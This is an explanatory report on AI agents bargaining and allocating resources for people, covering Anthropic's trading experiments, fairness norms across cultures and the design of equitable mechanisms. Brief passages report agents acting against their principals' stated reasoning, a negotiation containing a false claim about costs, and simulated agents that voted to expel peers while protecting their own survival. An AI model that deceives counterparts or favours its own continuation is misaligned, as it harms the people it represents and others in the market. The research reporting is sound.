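Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured such gaps in knowledge more systematically. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books on an open trading floor. Each participant also ranked ten books so the researchers could compare this ranking with the agent's.

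The agents put 61% of pairs of books in the same order as their users did. Ten books form 45 pairs, so an agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. But an agent that wrongly thinks its user prefers a history of Rome to a detective novel will try to get the wrong book, however well it bargains.

The agents traded well with the information they had. According to Anthropic, the market fell short mostly because agents did not know enough about their participants. Agents that know more can make both people in a trade better off, because each is more likely to get something they want, whereas better haggling can shift money from one person to the other, as when a bike sells for $65 instead of $38.

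Access to personal data may also create a new kind of inequality. An agent that can read years of messages and purchase records starts with much more information than a five-minute chat can provide. People who value their privacy or have trouble describing what they want may get worse results from the same model.

### Have newer models changed these results?

Newer models have made some of the old comparisons less relevant, since few people today would choose a 2022 model like GPT-3.5 as an agent. But companies still offer strong and cheap models side by side, and Project Deal found a gap between two models of the same generation. For Project Swap, in September 2026, Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected the negotiations more than the instructions did.

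Recent models still make bargaining errors. In an experiment by Erdogan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept 13 offers that would have lost money for its principal. In 11 of these cases, its written explanation recommended rejecting the offer. When a software safeguard blocked such a trade between two Sonnet agents, neither side gained anything.

Knowing more does not always help an agent get a better price. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), which includes negotiations between Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, found that better-informed agents made softer opening offers and conceded more. Better information did help one side in the auctions that Erdogan and colleagues ran, where each agent named a single price and so had no chance to make concessions.

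A larger model doesn't necessarily make a better market either. In the double auctions that Struski and colleagues ran, GPT-5.4 mini agents together gained more than GPT-5.4 agents did. That total doesn't show which model would win against the other. The 10 to 30 figure for the advantage of speed comes from models available in October 2025, and current assistants may be more patient.

### When the same idea of fairness prevents a deal

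Suppose a hotel's agent promises to leave every guest 20% of what a room is worth to that guest, and a guest's agent refuses any deal that leaves the guest less than that. The two agents follow the same rule, but both have to estimate what the room is worth to the guest. The hotel's agent estimates 100 dollars from past bookings, so it asks for 80. The guest's agent takes into account that the guest will be out all day, so it estimates 90 dollars and will pay at most 72. The deal fails, even if the room then stays empty.

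Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, analyses this problem. A deal under such rules requires

(1 − share offered to the buyer) × seller's estimate ≤ (1 − share the buyer requires) × buyer's estimate

If the two shares are equal, they cancel out, so trade is possible only if the seller's estimate is no higher than the buyer's. The hotel could make up for the disagreement by lowering the price to 72 dollars, which would leave the guest 28% of the hotel's estimate.

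The hotel could also offer proof of the data behind its estimate, which might give the guest's agent a reason to raise its own estimate. Proof that the hotel's agent followed the 20% rule would give no such reason, because it shows only that the price of 80 dollars is 80% of an estimate of 100 dollars.

In one of Xie's numerical examples, an item is worth either 1 or 3 to the buyer, with equal probability. The seller's data point to the right value 78% of the time and the buyer's 72% of the time. Suppose the seller's data suggest 3 and the buyer's suggest 1. The seller then estimates the value at 0.78 × 3 + 0.22 × 1 = 2.56, and the buyer estimates it at 0.28 × 3 + 0.72 × 1 = 1.56. If both apply the 20% rule, the seller asks for 2.05 and the buyer offers at most 1.25, so they don't trade. If each could see what the other's data suggested, both would estimate 2.16 and they could trade at 1.73.

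Such evidence can also help the seller charge more. Xie cites a field experiment by Dubé and Misra in which personalised prices raised a firm's expected profit by 19% over the best single price and cut consumers' total gain by 23%, but more than 60% of consumers paid less than they would have under the single price.

Proof that a seller follows its rule also lets buyers relax their own demands. In another of Xie's examples, buyers who cannot check a seller's restraint instruct their agents to insist on 25% of the value. When they can check it, they insist on only 5%, and the seller's payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10 before subtracting the cost of the proof. These results come from a mathematical model, and no AI agents took part.

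### What could an operator do about unequal agents?

An operator could replace haggling with a sealed-bid auction, or set a batch deadline, collecting all offers until a fixed time and treating them as simultaneous. A government or platform could also give everyone the same agent. These remedies address different causes of inequality.

| Cause | Second-price sealed-bid auction | Batch deadline | Common public agent |
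|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining skill | Removes most of it for buyers | Leaves it | Removes it if everyone uses the agent |
| Speed | Removes it if bidding stays open long enough | Removes it | Removes differences between agents, but not a bias towards early offers |
| Knowledge of the principal | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it unless the agent knows everyone equally well |

A second-price auction reduces the value of skill because a buyer's agent cannot do better than bidding honestly, and competition between buyers sets the price. In Project Deal, Opus asked for 60 dollars for a lab-grown ruby and several buyers pushed the price up to 65, while Haiku asked for 40 and came down to 35. In a second-price auction with the same bidders, both models would have received the second-highest bid.

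Sellers would still gain from choosing a good minimum price, especially for something like an old bike that only one colleague wants, where the single bidder pays exactly that minimum.

A batch deadline would make a customer's assistant wait, perhaps ten minutes, and then compare all the restaurants that had replied. The assistant should receive the proposals in random order in case it favours whichever it reads first. A hungry customer might not want to wait, though, and the deadline would not help an agent that bargains badly after the proposals have arrived.

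A common public agent could also help people who have no agent. Baronchelli describes a study by Laurito and colleagues in which AI assistants chose between descriptions of comparable products and papers. The assistants preferred descriptions written by language models more strongly than human judges did, so a person who writes their own pitch could be at a disadvantage. Giving everyone equal tokens wouldn't correct this, because a more skilful agent gets more out of the same budget.

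Richer people and companies could still buy something better than the public agent, in which case it would help poorer users but not make the market equal. A shared agent would also repeat its mistakes for everyone who used it. For instance, if it usually accepted the first proposal, businesses could exploit all its users with the same trick.

One agent could also act for both sides, like the mediator that Erdogan and colleagues tested, but it would have to decide how to split the gain between them. Suppose it set the price of a slot halfway between the student's valuation of 20 dollars and the clinic's valuation of 60. The clinic could lower the price from 40 dollars to 30 by claiming that it valued the slot at only 40.

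None of these remedies gives an agent the knowledge that Project Swap's agents lacked. Longer interviews would help, and so would asking the principal before closing a deal, which might have kept the agent from buying the second snowboard. Anthropic itself says people shouldn't use agents with no human intervention, as Project Deal did. Asking the principal takes time, though, so it works best in a market that doesn't reward the fastest agent.

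### How hard should an agent push?

Suppose the student and the clinic negotiate over the student's slot, with a surplus of 40 dollars to share. Each agent can bargain softly or hard. Two soft agents split the surplus equally. If one agent is hard and the other soft, the hard agent gets 30 dollars and the soft one gets 10. Two hard agents fail to agree and get nothing.

| | Clinic's agent is soft | Clinic's agent is hard |
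|---|---|---|
| Student's agent is soft | Student 20, clinic 20 | Student 10, clinic 30 |
| Student's agent is hard | Student 30, clinic 10 | No deal |

Pushing hard earns an agent 10 dollars more than bargaining softly if the other agent is soft, and 10 dollars less if the other also pushes hard. If neither agent can predict the other, there is an equilibrium in which each pushes hard half the time. A quarter of the deals then fail, and each side earns 15 dollars on average, instead of the 20 it would earn if both bargained softly. Each agent is serving its principal as well as it can, given what the other does, but both principals would prefer a rule that made both agents bargain softly.

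Experiments also suggest that hard bargaining leads to fewer deals. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) reports 1,080 simulated negotiations between driving agents, of which 750 ended in agreement. Agents with fairness-oriented goals generally reached agreement more often than pairs of aggressive agents. Some confrontations ended well after the agents acknowledged each other's points and reduced their demands. In Zhu and colleagues' simulated sales, OpenAI's o3 was the toughest negotiator overall, but it closed fewer deals than average as a seller, which held down its total profit.

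An agent can even act against its own principal's interests. Erdogan and colleagues describe a negotiation limited to six messages, in which a Claude Sonnet 5 seller refused a final price of 26 and got nothing. The deal would have given the seller 3.6, or 86% of the available gain, and the GPT-5.1 buyer 0.6. The conversation also contained a false claim about costs, and the researchers conclude that good bargaining includes checking what the other side says.

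False claims raise a harder question than tough offers, because an agent's loyalty to its principal can conflict with what it owes the other side. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for a user, notes that the user gives the agent private information and the authority to make binding commitments on the user's behalf. In the test, what an agent reveals changes the other side's concessions by a fixed formula, so researchers can calculate how much a disclosure worsens the user's deal. An agent that announced the student's lowest acceptable price would be honest but would not serve the student's interests.

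An agent can keep that price secret without lying. American lawyers need not reveal the lowest offer a client would accept, but they may not knowingly lie about material facts. Under a similar rule, an AI agent could decline to say what the student would accept but could not invent a rival buyer. That rule wouldn't settle every case. In the simulation by Zhu and colleagues, when a buyer's agent revealed a budget above the retail price, some sellers raised their price to match it. They could exploit the agent's mistake without lying.

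If agents routinely exploit each other's errors, people with weak agents will keep paying for mistakes they cannot see. One could argue that a seller's agent should take that money, because its job is to get the best deal for the seller. A developer that restrained only its own agents would also put its users at a disadvantage. In the example above, a clinic whose agent was known to be soft would get 10 dollars, and the student 30. It would therefore be more effective for a marketplace to limit every agent, for example by banning false claims or charges above the advertised price.

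Even with such limits, principals may want different things. One Project Deal participant told Claude to lowball at first, while another wanted colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". Haggling for a few extra dollars could have made the deal worse for him. An agent therefore needs to know how much its principal cares about the other person and about the price.

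## Do people in different cultures agree on what a fair allocation is?

How hard an agent should bargain depends partly on what its principal considers fair, and people disagree about fairness. They appeal to at least five rules: equal shares, need, merit, prior claim and rank. When the firm, the clinic and the student compete for two slots on the cluster, these rules can lead to different allocations.

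### Five rules for two slots

| Rule | Who gets the slots tonight | Total value in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Two of the three, by lot or in turn | 113 on average |
| Need | The clinic, which has urgent scans, and the student, who has no other computer | 80 |
| Merit | The firm and the student, who worked hardest to make their programs efficient | 110 |
| Prior claim | The firm and the clinic, which have had the slots until now | 150 |
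| Rank | The student and the clinic, if a university owns the cluster and puts its own members first and hospitals second | 80 |

The circumstances in the table are invented, and different ones would produce different winners. For example, if the clinic's scans could wait, the clinic would lose its claim of need.

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which both need and merit influenced how people divided things. Merit is hard to define, though. The firm's program may be efficient because its engineers worked hard, because they are talented, or because the firm could afford to hire them. NHH's *The talent paradox* (2026) describes a large US survey in which people accepted inequality caused by talent more readily than inequality caused by luck. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for whether people thought talent and luck were within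 anyone's control.

### Offers and refusals in 15 small societies

Economists often study fairness with the ultimatum game. A proposer receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. University students offer 40% to 45% on average, most often exactly half, and they refuse offers of 20% about half the time. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer, so a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

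Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, tested whether this holds outside universities. Field researchers ran the game with 564 pairs of players in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, for stakes worth at least a day's wages. Average offers ranged from about 25% among the Quichua of Ecuador to 57% in Lamalera, a whaling community in Indonesia. The table shows five of the societies in between.

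| Society | Average offer | Offers refused | Offers of 20% or less refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |

If the clinic and the student divided their 40-dollar surplus this way, with the clinic proposing, the student would get about 10 dollars at the Machiguenga average and about 23 at the Lamalera average. The price of the slot would be about 30 dollars in the first case and 43 in the second.

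Proposers did not commonly offer the smallest possible amount in any of the societies, but responders varied more. The Hadza and several other groups often refused low offers, as students do, while responders in about half of the societies behaved roughly as if only money mattered. Some of these groups are weak evidence because nobody in them received a low offer. The Tsimane are better evidence, because nearly half of their offers were 30% or less and they accepted every one. The Gnau and their neighbours the Au also refused offers of more than half, about as often as they refused smaller ones. Refusing a very unequal split is therefore common but not universal.

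Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and depended more on cooperation outside the family. Lamalera's whale hunters need large crews of unrelated people, while Machiguenga families are almost entirely self-sufficient.

### Luck and effort in 60 countries

The ultimatum game does not show whether people think somebody deserves a larger share. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues studied this in *Fairness Across the World* (2025; final version September 2026), with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. The polling company Gallup collected the data in 2018 from nationally representative samples.

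Each participant made a real decision about two workers who had done the same job online. One had earned 6 dollars and the other nothing. The participant, who had no money at stake, could leave the earnings as they were, move 1.50 dollars to the worker with nothing, or give each worker 3 dollars. Participants saw one of three versions:

- **Luck:** a lottery had decided who earned the money.
- **Merit:** the more productive worker had earned it.
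- **Cost:** a lottery had decided, and half of any money the participant moved would disappear.

The researchers measured inequality as the gap between the two workers' earnings divided by their total. This is 1 if the participant changes nothing, 0.5 for the middle option and 0 for an equal split. The 2020 draft of *Fairness Across the World*, by Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, reports that average inequality was 0.259 higher in the merit version than in the luck version, but only 0.050 higher in the cost version. The reason for the inequality mattered about five times as much as the waste from correcting it, so an operator who defends an allocation only by its high total value may convince few people.

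The experiment also shows how common three views of fairness are. Egalitarians want equal pay regardless of performance or luck. Meritocrats accept inequality due to performance but not luck, and libertarians accept inequality due to either. The libertarian view resembles the rule of prior claim because it leaves the money with whoever already has it.

Each participant saw only one version, so the researchers could estimate the sizes of these groups but not classify individuals. For example, if 30% of a country's participants split the money equally in the merit version and 40% accept some inequality in the luck version, the researchers would estimate 30% egalitarians, 40% libertarians and, as the remainder, 30% meritocrats.

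People disagree most about luck. Norwegians left the least inequality in the luck version and Chinese participants left the most. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* reports that most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from chance. If an operator held a lottery for the slots, many Norwegians might expect compensation for the loser, while many Chinese users might accept the result. This assumes that people think about computing time as they do about a worker's pay.

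The differences do not always follow the line between Western and other countries. In the 2020 draft, participants in Jordan and Egypt left less inequality in the luck version than those in Germany and Spain. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reports that Norway and the United States have similar shares of meritocrats, but Norway has more egalitarians and fewer libertarians than the United States.

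Across the 60 countries, meritocrats are more common where incomes are higher (a correlation of 0.62). The study cannot show why. People may learn to value merit in societies that reward it, or they may build such societies because they already value merit.

Even meritocrats can disagree about a particular case. One may think the trading firm owes its success to hard work, while another thinks it inherited its money and clients. *Why do we disagree about economic inequality?* (Folkestad, 2026) reports a similar argument by Cappelen and Tungodden, who co-wrote the study. They say that people who agree that effort should count more than luck can still disagree strongly about how much inequality to accept. So an agent that knows its principal's view of fairness may also need to know what the principal believes about the other parties.

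### How children share

If views of fairness differ between societies, children might learn them early. The review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes an experiment with 3- and 5-year-olds from seven cultural groups. Each child could share six or seven pieces of food with the experimenter. In four of the groups, the most common choice was to keep everything. Children became less selfish with age in several groups, but not all.

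In other experiments, children divide items between other people, so self-interest plays no part. When the number of items was odd, American children would rather throw one away than give one person more, according to *Is Distributional Justice Equivalent to Prosocial Sharing in Children’s Cognition?* Ugandan children tended to hand out the extra item. Chinese and German children gave more to those who had done more work, while Kenyan children did so less.

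Children's responses to need also differ across cultures, and the difference depends on the kind of need. *Preschoolers Favor Their Ingroup When Resources Are Limited* reports that American preschoolers gave more to poorer recipients, while Chinese preschoolers preferred equal shares. But when recipients had injuries of different severity, children from more collectivist cultures gave more to the badly injured than children from more individualistic cultures did.

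*Reward type influences adults' rejections of inequality* concludes that children in diverse cultures generally come to follow fairness norms as they grow older, but the age at which they start and the weight they give to merit and equality vary. Views can also change quickly with age within one country. In a Norwegian study that Almås and colleagues review, most fifth-graders were egalitarians, but from the seventh grade on most pupils were meritocrats.

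Adults may pass on their views through the way they treat children. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway decided how to divide money between two children who had done the same task. Tungodden, one of the researchers, told Science Norway in *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that acceptance of inequality among children was close to zero in Norway. In China, people accepted luck-based inequality between five-year-olds almost as much as between adults.

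### How much do these experiments prove?

One objection is that the games are unfamiliar, so people may have been confused or may have treated them like something they knew. Henrich and colleagues did find that play often resembled everyday dealings, and one researcher explained the game to the Aché by comparing it to the way they share meat. Players were also anonymous, which kept rank, friendship and past favours out of the decision. We may therefore learn little from the results about societies where those things determine who gets what.

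Confusion is a less convincing explanation for the differences. The same researcher, using the same procedure, found average offers of 26% among the Machiguenga, 34% among the Mapuche of Chile and 48% among students in Los Angeles. Changing the instructions usually affects students' offers much less. But some samples were tiny, with only ten pairs of Kazakhs, and Henrich and colleagues concede that differences between the experimenters may explain some of the variation.

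The same word, such as "luck", can also mean different things in different cultures. Tungodden notes that in some cultures there is no such thing as luck, because everything that happens has a meaning. A participant who believes that fate chose the winner of the lottery may leave the money with the winner for a reason that the label "libertarian" doesn't capture.

A second objection is that people within a society differ more than societies do. In the ultimatum games, a proposer's society explained only about 12% of the variation in individual offers. Among the Hadza, the average offer was 40% in a big camp and 27% in small camps. Average offers can still differ widely between societies, and an operator who must choose one rule for a whole country has reason to care about the average. But an agent represents one person, and it would often be wrong if it guessed that person's view of fairness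 from their nationality.

People may also say one thing and do another. The 60-country study reduces this problem because its participants moved real money, though hypothetical questions may work nearly as well. *Just Cheap Talk?* (Hufe and Weishaar, 2025) found that a survey without real money gave almost the same results as an experiment with it, and that people's views were stable over time. *Fairness and Support for Redistribution* (Harrs and Sterba, 2025) compared choices in games with political opinions in the United States and five European countries, and found that egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians differed greatly in their support for taxes and transfers. *An agenda for real-world fairness* (Fehr and Wu, 2026) points to behaviour outside the laboratory, such as workers who put in less effort after a pay cut they consider unfair.

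These replies are a weaker guide to what people do when their own money is at stake. Almås and colleagues describe a study of Norwegian 15-year-olds in which two participants each earned 50 kroner, about 5 dollars, and one of them then divided the 100 kroner between them. Egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians would all consider an equal split fair, because both had earned the same amount. On average, the participants who divided the money gave away less than half, though closer to half than to nothing. A principal who would split a surplus equally between strangers may therefore want their own agent to get them more than half.

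### How do AI agents divide things by default?

The dictator game is an ultimatum game in which the other player cannot refuse. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) found that language models playing it often strongly prefer fair splits, but that the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model, significantly affected their choices. The company that writes these instructions can therefore influence how generous its customers' agents are.

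An equal split in this game doesn't show which view of fairness a model follows because, as Almås and colleagues point out, all three views recommend equal shares when nobody has earned the money. To tell the views apart, researchers could give models the 60-country task, in which one worker has either performed better or been luckier, and compare their answers with those of people in each country.

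*Fair Like Us?* (2026) compares how models and people judge finished allocations. In one set of cases, people considered envy-free allocations fair 81% of the time. The figure was 66% for proportional allocations, in which each of n people gets at least 1/n of the total value by their own valuation, and between 39% and 48% for three weaker standards. One of these weaker standards, which Budish's course-allocation method meets, allows envy over a single object.

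Models' answers favored envy-free allocations more clearly than people's did, and models accepted the weaker standards less often. This could cause problems when goods can't be divided, because some envy may then be unavoidable. If a university asked students' agents to approve a timetable, the agents might reject one that many of the students would accept.

The language of a negotiation can matter too. In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had four older models from OpenAI and Anthropic play 4,320 games against one another in English, Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi, with the same rules and incentives in each language. The table shows results from the ultimatum game, which had 100 units to divide and was played 360 times in each language. Unlike in the standard game, the players could negotiate for several turns.

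| Language | Average first offer | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3 | 93.1% |
| Hindi | 45.1 | 88.3% |
| Gujarati | 43.2 | 84.4% |
| Punjabi | 38.0 | 86.7% |

Agents offered significantly less in Punjabi than in any other language. They agreed significantly less often in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English, although the responder's average earnings did not differ significantly between languages. In a buying and selling game, language had no significant effect on how the two sides divided the gain. When agents exchanged two kinds of resources, they traded more in the Indian languages than in English, about 19 units compared with 16.

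The English agents received no instruction about language, while the others were told to "speak and bargain only in" their assigned language. This instruction might explain part of the gap with English, but not why offers were lower in Punjabi than in Hindi and Gujarati. Sinha and colleagues found similar patterns when they repeated the ultimatum game with differently worded instructions.

The models may have learned bargaining habits from Punjabi texts, or they may be less competent in Punjabi. The experiment did not compare the models with Punjabi speakers, so it cannot show which explanation is right. In either case, a user could get a different deal by changing the language of the app.

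People may not want an agent to copy their own behaviour. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,658 participants in total. In the dictator game, participants rated 8 of 11 possible splits as less appropriate when a language model chose them on a person's behalf than when a human did. These included every split that left the dictator with more than the other player. An agent that keeps 70% for its principal could therefore attract more blame than a principal who makes the same choice themselves.

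### When an agent misreads its principal's idea of fairness

A sound mechanism still depends on agents reporting their principals' preferences accurately. Suppose the cluster's three principals vote through their agents on whether to allocate slots by turns or by need. The clinic and the student prefer need, and the firm prefers turns. With only two options, no voter can gain by lying, so need should win 2–1. But if all three agents run on a model that assumes people want equal shares, they will vote 3–0 for turns.

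Strategy-proofness cannot correct an honest mistake, and the unanimous result gives the operator no reason to suspect one. Adding voters would not help if their agents made the same error, though different errors might at least partly cancel out.

In a negotiation, the mistake can prevent a deal that both sides want. Suppose the clinic offers the student 28 dollars for a slot that the student values at 20. The student would get 8 dollars of the 40-dollar surplus, or 20%, and would happily accept. If the student's agent copied the students in ultimatum games, it would refuse such an offer about half the time. That would cost the student 4 dollars on average and the clinic 16.

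The opposite mistake is harder to see. Another student might feel insulted by 28 dollars and prefer no deal, but an agent designed only to maximize money would accept. The records would then show a successful trade with a gain of 8 dollars for the student.

Hufe and Weishaar's results suggest that an agent could simply ask its principal what they consider fair. It could describe two workers with unequal pay and ask what to do if the difference came from luck, and then if it came from performance. Both questions are necessary, because somebody who equalises pay in the luck case could be an egalitarian or a meritocrat. The agent should also ask how to behave when the principal's own money is at stake. The Norwegian teenagers' choices suggest that this answer may be less generous, but people hold language models to a higher standard, which could make it more generous.

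## Can one mechanism be equitable under different political systems?

An agent can ask its principal what they consider fair, but a shared computing cluster needs one rule for all its users, and that rule has to fit the politics of the places where they live. Political systems differ on what people may buy, who may take part, who hands out the starting budgets and who keeps the register of participants. Anyone running an auction, a token market or a vote has to settle these points first.

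### What may be bought

Many people who accept an auction for computing time would object to one for urgent doctor's appointments. Roth (2007), in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets*, studies transactions that some people want to make and others want to prevent. Californians voted 60 to 40 in 1998 to ban restaurants from selling horse meat, which people elsewhere eat. Most societies once condemned lending at interest and now accept it, but scholars commonly interpret Islamic law as forbidding it. A cluster operator that charged interest on borrowed tokens might therefore exclude some Muslim users.

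People often object to a transaction only because it involves money. Many countries ban the sale of kidneys, but doctors have come to accept exchanges in which two patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Tokens may avoid some objections in the same way, at least until people can exchange them for ordinary money, which Tomašev and colleagues would partly allow. But even a price in tokens can offend people. Roth notes that people accept the sale of supplies after a disaster at the old price but condemn a higher one, and an auction would raise the price automatically.

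The philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that what a good means to a society should determine how people get it. If a society sees medical care as something for the sick, money shouldn't buy a place at the front of the queue. An operator could follow this idea by issuing separate tokens for computing time and for appointments. But users would then lose one of the main advantages of a shared currency, the ability to accept lower priority for one kind of good in return for higher priority for the other.

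Michael Sandel, in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), distinguishes two objections to markets. The first is that they are unfair when some people are poor or desperate, and the second is that buying and selling can corrupt the good itself. Giving everyone equal tokens partly answers the first objection but not the second, because people would still be buying votes.

### Who takes part, and on whose terms

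United States law has not yet settled whether a shop may turn away a customer's agent. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) describes Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose browser can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon argued that the agent entered its store without permission, disguised as an ordinary browser, and a judge blocked the agent. An appeals court cancelled that order in August 2026, reasoning that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, but the case continues.

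A token market also needs a rule for who receives tokens. One state may include only citizens, another all residents, and a third also companies or religious communities. A foreign student could therefore bid in one country but not in another.

Letting current participants decide who belongs is risky for anyone unpopular. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), AI agents shared a simulated lake and could vote to expel one another. Seven of the eight models tested favoured their own survival over a peer's. Agents running on Qwen 3.5 122B approved their own bill 85% of the time when it named another agent for removal, and 3% when it named them.

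Whoever sets the budgets and prices also becomes answerable for the results. Candelon and colleagues cite the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who observed that people find market outcomes easier to bear when nobody has set the price. With a designed mechanism, someone has set the rules and may also profit from them. Candelon and colleagues describe an Oxford study of 258 Uber drivers in Britain. Uber changed the algorithm that sets its prices in 2023. Trips then cost passengers more, but what drivers earned per hour, after inflation, dropped from more than £22 to slightly above £19. Uber's share of fares rose from about 25% to 29%. Uber said it did not recognise the figures.

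A government that keeps the identity register could remove a dissident from it, and a company that keeps it could close a critic's account. If several services share the register, that person would lose their tokens, votes and reputation all at once. An operator can reduce the danger by using several registrars, hiding bids from them and allowing appeals to a court, though appeals help only where courts are independent.

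### People without agents

Some people can't afford an agent, and others don't want one for reasons of privacy or conscience. Suppose a hospital releases 100 appointments at nine o'clock and 200 patients try to book one, 40 of them by phone. If the hospital serves requests in the order they arrive, agents can take every appointment before the first phone call ends.

The hospital could instead collect requests until noon and hold a lottery. Every patient would have a 50% chance, and about 20 appointments would go to people who phoned. The hospital would have to count each patient once, or those with agents could improve their chances by also phoning. If appointments went to the most urgent cases instead, a nurse could ask callers the same questions that agents answer.

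An auction is harder to open up in this way. A clerk could take a bid such as "up to 50 tokens for any morning", and under a second-price rule the caller would need no bidding skill. But people who object to bidding for medical care would still have to bid. To respect their objection, a society would have to provide some appointments outside the auction and pay staff to handle them.

### Are equal tokens neutral between ways of life?

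A market that gives everyone equal tokens can reasonably be called neutral. If a monk, a surfer and a trader each get 300, the operator doesn't have to judge whose life is best. Each has to spend more tokens to get things that others also want. Governments with very different values could, in principle, use the same market.

The claim is weaker for goods that people can only enjoy together. A village that wants to keep its forest has to outbid the loggers, and each villager has a reason to save their tokens and let the neighbours spend theirs.

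The economist Amartya Sen raised another objection in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, which is that people differ in what they can do with the same resources. Suppose two students have 300 tokens each and an hour of computing costs 30, so each can buy ten hours. One of them is blind and needs half of her hours to convert course material into speech, which leaves five for study. To give both students the same study time, the operator would have to give her 400 of the 600 tokens, and each would then study for about 6.7 hours. Sen would compare people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be.

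Dworkin replied that his scheme already covers such cases because it counts physical and mental abilities among a person's resources. It would compensate the blind student through insurance, but her payment would depend on how much insurance people would have bought, so it might not bring her to 400 tokens. Sen's approach requires a list of the capabilities that matter. He left the choice of capabilities largely to public debate, so one country might include religious study while another includes only health and work.

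Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, rejects luck egalitarianism, her term for the aim of compensating people for bad luck. She argues that it denies help to people whose troubles are their own fault, bases help for others on pity for them as inferiors, and requires intrusive judgements about who is responsible for what. Under this approach, a user who gambled away all their tokens could lose access to a doctor, and the blind student would have to base her claim on being worse off than others.

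For Anderson, the point of equality is to end oppression and create a community whose members stand as equals. She would guarantee law-abiding citizens "effective access to the social conditions of their freedom at all times". She notes that disabled people have campaigned against badly designed public spaces and demeaning stereotypes. On the cluster, her approach might mean providing course material that already works with speech, so that the blind student needs no extra tokens. Her view also exposes a danger that remains under equal budgets, because an employer could pressure its staff into handing over their tokens.

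In a reply to Anderson, Arneson (1999) describes the view she criticizes as the claim that only voluntary choice or faulty conduct can justify unequal prospects. Arneson's later paper, *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000), defends a less strict position that gives more weight to helping people the worse off they are, and less if they are responsible for their situation. Under this position, a careless person in desperate need still has a claim. Other defenders say that an insulting way of paying compensation does not show that unchosen disadvantages are fair, and is a reason to pay it differently. For instance, the operator could add tokens automatically when a doctor certifies a need.

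Anderson's alternative isn't neutral between political systems either. She bases people's claims on their equal standing as citizens of a democratic state, and a society organised by rank would reject that basis. Her guarantee is to citizens, so it also leaves open what access to the cluster a foreign student is owed.

### What does fairness cost?

The price of fairness, the value given up for an allocation that someone considers fair, can be expressed as a share:

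price of fairness = (highest total value − total value of the fair allocation) ÷ highest total value

The highest possible total for the two computing slots is 150 dollars. A fair lottery gives each pair of principals an equal chance, so its average total is (150 + 110 + 80) ÷ 3, or about 113 dollars. Reserving both slots for health and education gives them to the clinic and the student, for a total of 80 dollars.

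In the last two columns, an extra dollar again matters five times as much to the student, so a slot is worth 100 to them and the highest total is 190.

| Rule | Total in dollars | Loss | Total if the student's dollars count five times | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 150 | 0% | 150 | 21% |
| Fair lottery | 113 | 24% | 167 | 12% |
| Both slots for health and education | 80 | 47% | 160 | 16% |

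The auction goes from having the smallest loss to having the largest. It beats the lottery if the student's dollars count less than 3.75 times as much as the others', and does worse if they count more than that. The right weight can't be determined from the bids, so somebody has to choose it.

Even people who agreed on the weight could disagree about the result. A 47% loss might be acceptable if the clinic's patients would otherwise wait another day for their scans, but wasteful if the scans weren't urgent. The calculation also leaves out who bears the loss and whether they had any say in it.

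### Letting participants vote on the rule

Participants could choose the allocation rule themselves. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) tested this with online workers in the UK and the US. In each round, four players received coins and could put some into a shared fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them. One player got 10 coins, and the other three got 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each, depending on the group.

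Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins and three poor players each put in both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| How the rule divides the fund | Rich player receives | Each poor player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| By coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| By the fraction of their own coins that players contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Under the last rule, the rich player ends the round with 7.5 coins but would have had 10 by contributing nothing. In the experiment, rich players contributed less under this rule when the others were poorer.

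The researchers trained an AI system to design a fourth rule. They built simulated players that imitated people, then adjusted the rule to win as many of the simulated players' votes as possible. New participants played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a bonus game. Each rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less.

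The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against equal division, 60.8% against division by coins and 54.5% against division by fraction. In the most unequal groups, it won 47.4% against division by fraction, but the difference was not reliable. Like division by fraction, the AI's rule rewarded players by the fraction they contributed, but it gave almost nothing to those who put in less than about half.

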